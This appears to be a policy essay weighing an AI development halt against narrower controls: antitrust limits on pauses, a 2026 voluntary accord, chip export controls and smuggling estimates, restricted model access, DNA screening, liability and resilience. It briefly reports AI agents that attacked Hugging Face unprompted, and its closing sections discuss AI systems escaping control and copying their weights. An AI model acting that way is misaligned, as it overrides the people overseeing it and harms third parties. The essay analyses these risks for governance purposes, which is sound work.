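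Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause: companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, submit to a common auditor, or follow a legal requirement. After a breakthrough, all four share a weakness, because a developer that notifies its rivals of a dangerous capability also tells them that the capability is possible. That hint would be valuable to a rival that cheated, so the notice should probably go to an auditor or a government, which could order the others to pause without explaining exactly why.

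An agreement between the companies could also conflict with antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to hold back better products is close to what a cartel does. Safety is a poor defence, as a society of engineers found when it banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that a trade group could not overrule that decision.

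The law allows a company to stop on its own, and companies can usually share safety research. The legal risk grows as they move towards agreeing on who may train which models and when. A common auditor would reduce direct contact between them, but an agreement to obey the auditor could still create legal risk.

Government involvement is the most reliable solution to the antitrust problem. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law, or it could require the pause by law so that they wouldn't need an agreement. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Nobody has tried to use it to slow an industry down, and doing so would require a willing administration.

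### The White House accord

The Trump administration did bring the companies together, though for a different purpose. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he calls super intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* places Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting.

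The accord has four layers of oversight: internal company controls, internal audits, independent outside audits, and board supervision. If companies carried these out well, they could catch some of the failures behind the Hugging Face incident. The outside audits also resemble part of what Amodei wants from embedded evaluators. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord is not legally binding, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Axios summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The administration was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, the accord provides only a weak way to detect problems and no way to respond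 to them.

Two and a half weeks earlier, several executives had supported something stronger, Amodei's call for pacing. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it within hours, according to Parekh, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Their companies kept competing much as before. In late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index of model intelligence, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 available by late October and Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. It announced only at the end of November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse.

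This record shows that an endorsement by itself changes very little, as the 2023 letter had already suggested. The endorsements may still have been sincere, since most of the work on those models must have begun before September, and the executives had supported a joint slowdown, which nobody had yet arranged.

### Self-interest, and whether pacing is enough

David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The worry is that the leading companies will help write rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow, and that a regulator will depend on those companies for its experts. Anthropic's finances add to the suspicion, since Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. When Anthropic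 first raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

Amodei's plan is better judged by its details than by his motives, and several details count against the charge of regulatory capture. The law would apply only at or near the frontier. The waiting period would burden the leading company most, because a follower that only matched existing models might never trigger it. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. An industry trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite. Sacks's objection is stronger against the power to block models, since a well-connected company could use that power to delay a rival.

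Other critics accept that Amodei is worried but think the plan asks for far too little. Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally and use the decision to raise the alarm. Anthropic replies in its June article that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. OpenAI quickly matched Mythos Preview, which supports this. A company that stopped alone might still shock governments into acting, as advocates of a unilateral stop are counting on, but no leading company has tested this.

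Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but objects that competition from Anthropic also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Better practices in exchange for faster development is a bad trade if even the best practices in the industry are inadequate. The history of the scaling policies supports both Amodei and Mowshowitz. Other companies copied Anthropic's idea within months, and then Anthropic and OpenAI both weakened their policies under competitive pressure.

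A longer compulsory wait would address the complaint that pacing is too weak, but America's lead over China limits how long it could be. By Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day wait that bound only American companies would delay the automation of most white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, while the best Chinese models trail by roughly four to eight months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat, since they learn from American models, and Amodei favors tighter export controls to hold them back. Still, the United States could not go far beyond 90 days without either giving up most of its lead or bringing China into the arrangement. An arrangement that included China would be harder to verify than a halt, because each country's inspectors would have to know which model had helped with which research inside the other's most secretive companies.

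## Can narrower controls do the work of a halt?

Maintaining a halt or a pacing agreement would require the United States and China to each know what goes on inside the other's AI companies. Targeted controls, which restrict one input, one kind of access or one use of AI, may require much less of this knowledge. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University in Australia, argues for them in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026).

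Amir argues against the most reasonable version of a halt, a conditional slowdown that covers only the most capable systems and begins at agreed danger levels. He objects that each side would have to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He thinks nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but not for enforcing them, because warheads need rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, methods, chips and people spread across the world economy. Instead of trying to halt AI, he would restrict its most dangerous uses, choosing limits that benefit whoever adopts them, whatever their rivals do.

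He overstates the difficulty of inspection, since the largest training runs need visible facilities. His point about trust is stronger. But a halt could also enforce itself, because in Gan's game a sufficiently frightened government pauses whatever its rival does. Whether a limit enforces itself therefore depends on how much a government fears the alternative, as well as on how narrow the limit is. At the level of fear Washington has shown so far, a halt does not enforce itself.

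### Lethal force and crisis calls

Amir's first example is a rule that a human with enough time and information to decide must authorise any use of lethal force. He argues that a commander has reason to want this rule even without trusting an enemy, because a military whose systems escalate without permission endangers itself first.

Governments had a chance to adopt such a rule in November 2026, when the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The members settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose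 legal status is undecided. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) also blames American opposition.

If human control benefited every military regardless of its rivals, they would have given up nothing under a treaty requiring it. Countries that reject a binding rule usually want to keep their options open, though they can still choose to follow it, and Trump and Xi agreed that same week that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A general gains little by letting software decide whether to start a nuclear war. But if the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the pilot loses the drone unless it can pick its own target, and a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond. In those cases removing the human brings an immediate advantage, and the pressure to do so grows when the enemy does it. Amir's claim seems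 right for decisions about escalation but wrong for much of the battlefield. Breaches would also be hard to detect, because the same drone can fly with or without human approval.

Amir hopes that middle powers such as Australia can draft rules that rivals would not propose to each other. Canada did something similar with the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which most countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China did not.

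His second example, crisis communication, is much stronger. A direct line costs almost nothing, and both sides gain if it prevents a war that neither wants. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline requires only that the rival answer, but in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September could fail in the same way, but it is still worth having.

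Neither limit restricts what anyone may build, so they could prevent some wars and accidents but not the development of a more dangerous system. Some sceptics would reject anything more ambitious. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly increase a state's power. If they are right, states will be least likely to keep the most important limits without outside enforcement.

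### How chip export controls work

Chip controls don't rely on restraint by the rival. An American company needs a licence to send a listed chip to a listed country, and the rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS, the Commerce Department office that runs the system, introduced its controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip for China, the H20, and in April 2025 the government required licences for that too.

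US policy then loosened. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to judge licence applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, as Baker McKenzie explains. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, but Chinese companies have ordered few.

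Since then the government has concentrated on closing loopholes in the rules. In May it confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need licences for advanced chips wherever they are, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still legally rent American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule that closed most of this gap on 19 November. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,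 because the chips might be sent on to China.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for the draft treaty's limits, that many chips would take 38 days to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. BIS adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked. A Chinese company could therefore still rent a useful amount without a licence, especially for experiments, though not enough to compete at the frontier.

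### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

Amir cites chips as evidence that restriction fails. He writes that within a year of the first controls, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, was producing advanced processors for a Huawei phone, even though the controls were meant to stop it from making such chips. But making one advanced chip is much easier than making millions, and the computing power available for AI depends on the total number of chips.

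Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4 per cent as much computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure even though it assumes that Huawei makes two million chips.

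The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpile this year. If it then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

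Other figures look better for China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that domestic companies sold 1.65 million of the four million AI cards shipped in China in 2025. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* cites tests in which the newest Chinese chips beat the H20 by 50 to 150 percent. These numbers show that the controls have given Huawei a home market with little foreign competition. They are much weaker evidence of whether China can catch up, because Nvidia deliberately weakened the H20 and a large share of a market short of chips is still a small amount of computing power.

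It is uncertain how much of the shortage the controls caused. American companies would have bought more chips even without the controls, and China itself restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again in July 2025. But the limits on chipmaking equipment and memory are clearly holding Huawei back.

The controls have affected Chinese models much less than Chinese hardware. Chinese developers have about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States but trail by only a few months, because one training run needs few chips and they can learn from American models. The controls should matter more if AI systems come to do most AI research, which would take far more computing power. They would then slow a Chinese attempt to exploit such a breakthrough, but would not slow the American company that made it.

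### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power and about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the chips that indictments and news investigations allege went missing, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may have ended up elsewhere, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave a median estimate of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each might handle, which gave 700,000.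 The two estimates are fairly close, but both depend heavily on guesses about unobserved smuggling.

Most of the known smuggling volume comes from two cases, neither of which has been through a trial that settled the facts. In the first, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The second involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Investigators also suspect Megaspeed of selling Chinese companies remote access, according to McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*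 notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

A hundredth of the smuggled chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 in about 25 days. Smuggling therefore matters a great deal to whether China can train a good model at all, even though it has little effect on the balance between the two countries. It also suggests that enforcing a halt by counting chips could be hard. After three years of controls, the best public estimate of the number of missing chips still varies fivefold, and dummy servers apparently satisfied some auditors. An international register that tracked chips from the factory onward should do better.

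### Restricting access: Project Glasswing

Access controls allow a model to exist but limit who can use it. The most prominent example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this differential access, meaning that the people who protect important systems get a dangerous tool before anyone else.

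Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws within two months. The company then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

How much the restriction achieved depends on what Mythos Preview could do that other models could not. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend. The two models had looked equal in some earlier comparisons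 because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. OpenAI had therefore not caught up as fully in April as those comparisons suggested.

The evidence was mixed on whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by twenty-one large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models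 were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview was better mainly at judging how serious they were and raising fewer false alarms.

This makes the restricted release look sensible. It denied attackers the skill in which the model was furthest ahead, and gave defenders money and help for work that needed doing anyway. But this arrangement could not last. Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and the first ones with public weights took only about five. The 200 organisations also could not fix everyone's software. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools, but said on 2 June that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, and the government ordered its withdrawal within days.

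A company that sells access more widely has to rely on checking its customers. It can ask who they are and what they want to do, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. These checks work against careless criminals, but less well against a state that can set up a respectable-looking company. They stop working when people can run a similar model on their own machines.

Every control in this family depends on keeping the weights secret. Companies can store them in only a few places, limit which employees can reach them and slow the connections out of the data centre. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 12 days to copy a terabyte, which gives security staff time to notice. By Amir's standard, protecting weights is an almost ideal limit, since a company benefits from it whatever its competitors do. But companies mostly guard against their own losses, and a stolen model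 would largely harm others. Governments therefore have a reason to demand more security than companies would choose. The United States created an export control on the weights of advanced closed models in January 2025, but stopped enforcing it four months later, and the new chip rule formally removes it.

### Rules on dangerous uses

Some dangerous projects have a step that nobody can complete on a computer. To make a virus from a design, for example, most people have to order DNA from a company that synthesises it. The supplier can compare the order with a database of dangerous sequences, check the customer and refuse to deliver. Many large suppliers have screened orders this way voluntarily since 2009.

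Screening works no matter which model produced the design, or whether a model was involved at all, so it is as effective after a model's weights are public as before. But it has to cover nearly every supplier, because a buyer whom one company refuses can try another, split an order into harmless-looking pieces or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. AI can also help people get past screening. In 2025 Microsoft scientists used protein-design tools to alter known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the makers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. They will have to keep updating it for as long as the design tools improve.

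Mandatory screening needs far less international cooperation than a halt. A government could require it at home without waiting for a treaty, and the country would be somewhat safer even if others did not follow. But no equivalent control exists for hacking, where the attacker needs only a computer, or for persuasion and fraud.

Liability covers more kinds of harm. If developers have to pay for the damage their models cause, they have a reason to look for dangers that no official has thought of. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when few people know what careful AI development looks like. Strict liability removes that requirement, but the victim still has to prove that the model caused the harm.

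Legal liability works poorly for the largest disasters. Suppose a company with assets of $500 billion considers releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $500 million. It will therefore spend up to a tenth of what it should to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate disasters, but no insurer could cover trillions of dollars, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Some legal scholars would let courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, so that companies pay while they still can. Even then, courts would find it hard to collect from a foreign developer or from volunteers who modified a public model.

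### Building defences

If a capability is going to spread, governments can also prepare for it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that policy should aim for resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They think AI will change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did, because organisations take years to adopt new tools.

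They object to restricting the technology for several reasons. As training gets cheaper, a government has to police more people to keep a capability rare. If a few licensed companies provide everyone's AI, one failure affects everyone, and society will have built no defences if the restriction fails. They also doubt that developers can make a model refuse harmful work, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the customer is a shop or a fraudster. An email filter or a bank's fraud check is more likely to stop the fraud.

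The events of 2026 support the first of these arguments, since a restricted hacking ability became public within months. They are harder to reconcile with a gradual change, because defenders who expected to have years had less than six months.

Software shows both the promise of resilience and its main difficulty. Anthropic says the bottleneck for defenders has moved from finding flaws to checking the reported ones, telling the people responsible and getting repairs into use. AI can write many of the repairs and convert old programs into languages that rule out common errors. But a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 was able to build its attacks on Firefox this way. Browsers update themselves within days, but hospitals and water companies often run equipment that nobody has updated for years. Owners with no technical staff gain little from learning about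 more flaws.

Biological defences take longer. Regulators first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and governments have since adopted a goal of 100 days. Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and routine testing of sewage for new pathogens would help before a vaccine was ready. They would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus, because natural pandemics will still happen. They are underfunded because governments tend to lose interest in preparing once a pandemic is over.

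Defences meet Amir's test better than anything else in this section. A country that repairs its software is safer whether or not its rivals do the same, and no inspections are needed. Defences also remain useful after a model's weights are public, when most other controls no longer work.

### If the danger is the system itself

People who want a halt can accept nearly all of this and still object that narrower controls don't address the risk of losing control of an AI system. Export controls, customer checks, screening and lawsuits are mostly ways to refuse, catch or punish people who want to misuse AI. Scher wants a treaty to gain time to learn how to build very capable systems safely. A system that escaped its developer's control would already be running on legal chips inside a company that had passed all the checks.

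Narrower controls would give some protection against an escaped AI system, as long as it was not much more capable than the people and programs defending against it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July are a small example. No customer had asked for the attack, and no one had smuggled chips. But the threat of liability might have made OpenAI more careful beforehand, and stronger security at either company could have stopped the agents. Protecting model weights would also make it harder for a system to copy itself elsewhere, and DNA suppliers can refuse an order from a program as easily as one from a person.

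Resilience depends on surviving a failure and learning from it, but supporters of a halt fear a first failure that leaves no one to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that intelligence alone gives a system little power, and that organisations will not hand important work to AI that has not proved reliable. The second claim was easier to believe before companies let thousands of agents work with little supervision. Still, nobody has shown that a system could defeat every defence at once, and estimates of that risk vary enormously.

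A halt is meant to stop leading companies from building such a system, and none of the four families of controls does that. But a halt protects people only while it lasts, and it does little about models that already exist. The table compares these options on the questions that matter after a breakthrough.

| Measure | Who must comply | Does a breach show? | After the capability has spread | Against a system that escapes control |
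|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Chipmakers, exporters and data centres in many countries | Sometimes; smugglers may have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents | Still limit new training and large-scale use abroad | Little effect on a developer with legal chips |
| Restricted access | Each company that has the capability | Misuse often shows to the provider; theft may not | Fails once similar weights are public | Secure weights make copying harder |
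| Rules on use, and liability | Suppliers, users and developers | At a checkpoint such as a DNA order; otherwise after harm | Screening still works; liability works only against those who can pay | Encourages care beforehand; blocks a few routes to harm |
| Defences | Nobody abroad; owners of software and public health bodies at home | Weak spots show in tests, or in an attack | Still work, if repairs arrive in time | Help against a system of limited ability |
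| Halt | Every developer near the frontier, in both the United States and China | Large training runs probably; small runs and new methods often not | Holds back successors, not existing copies | Prevents it from being built, if the halt begins in time and holds |
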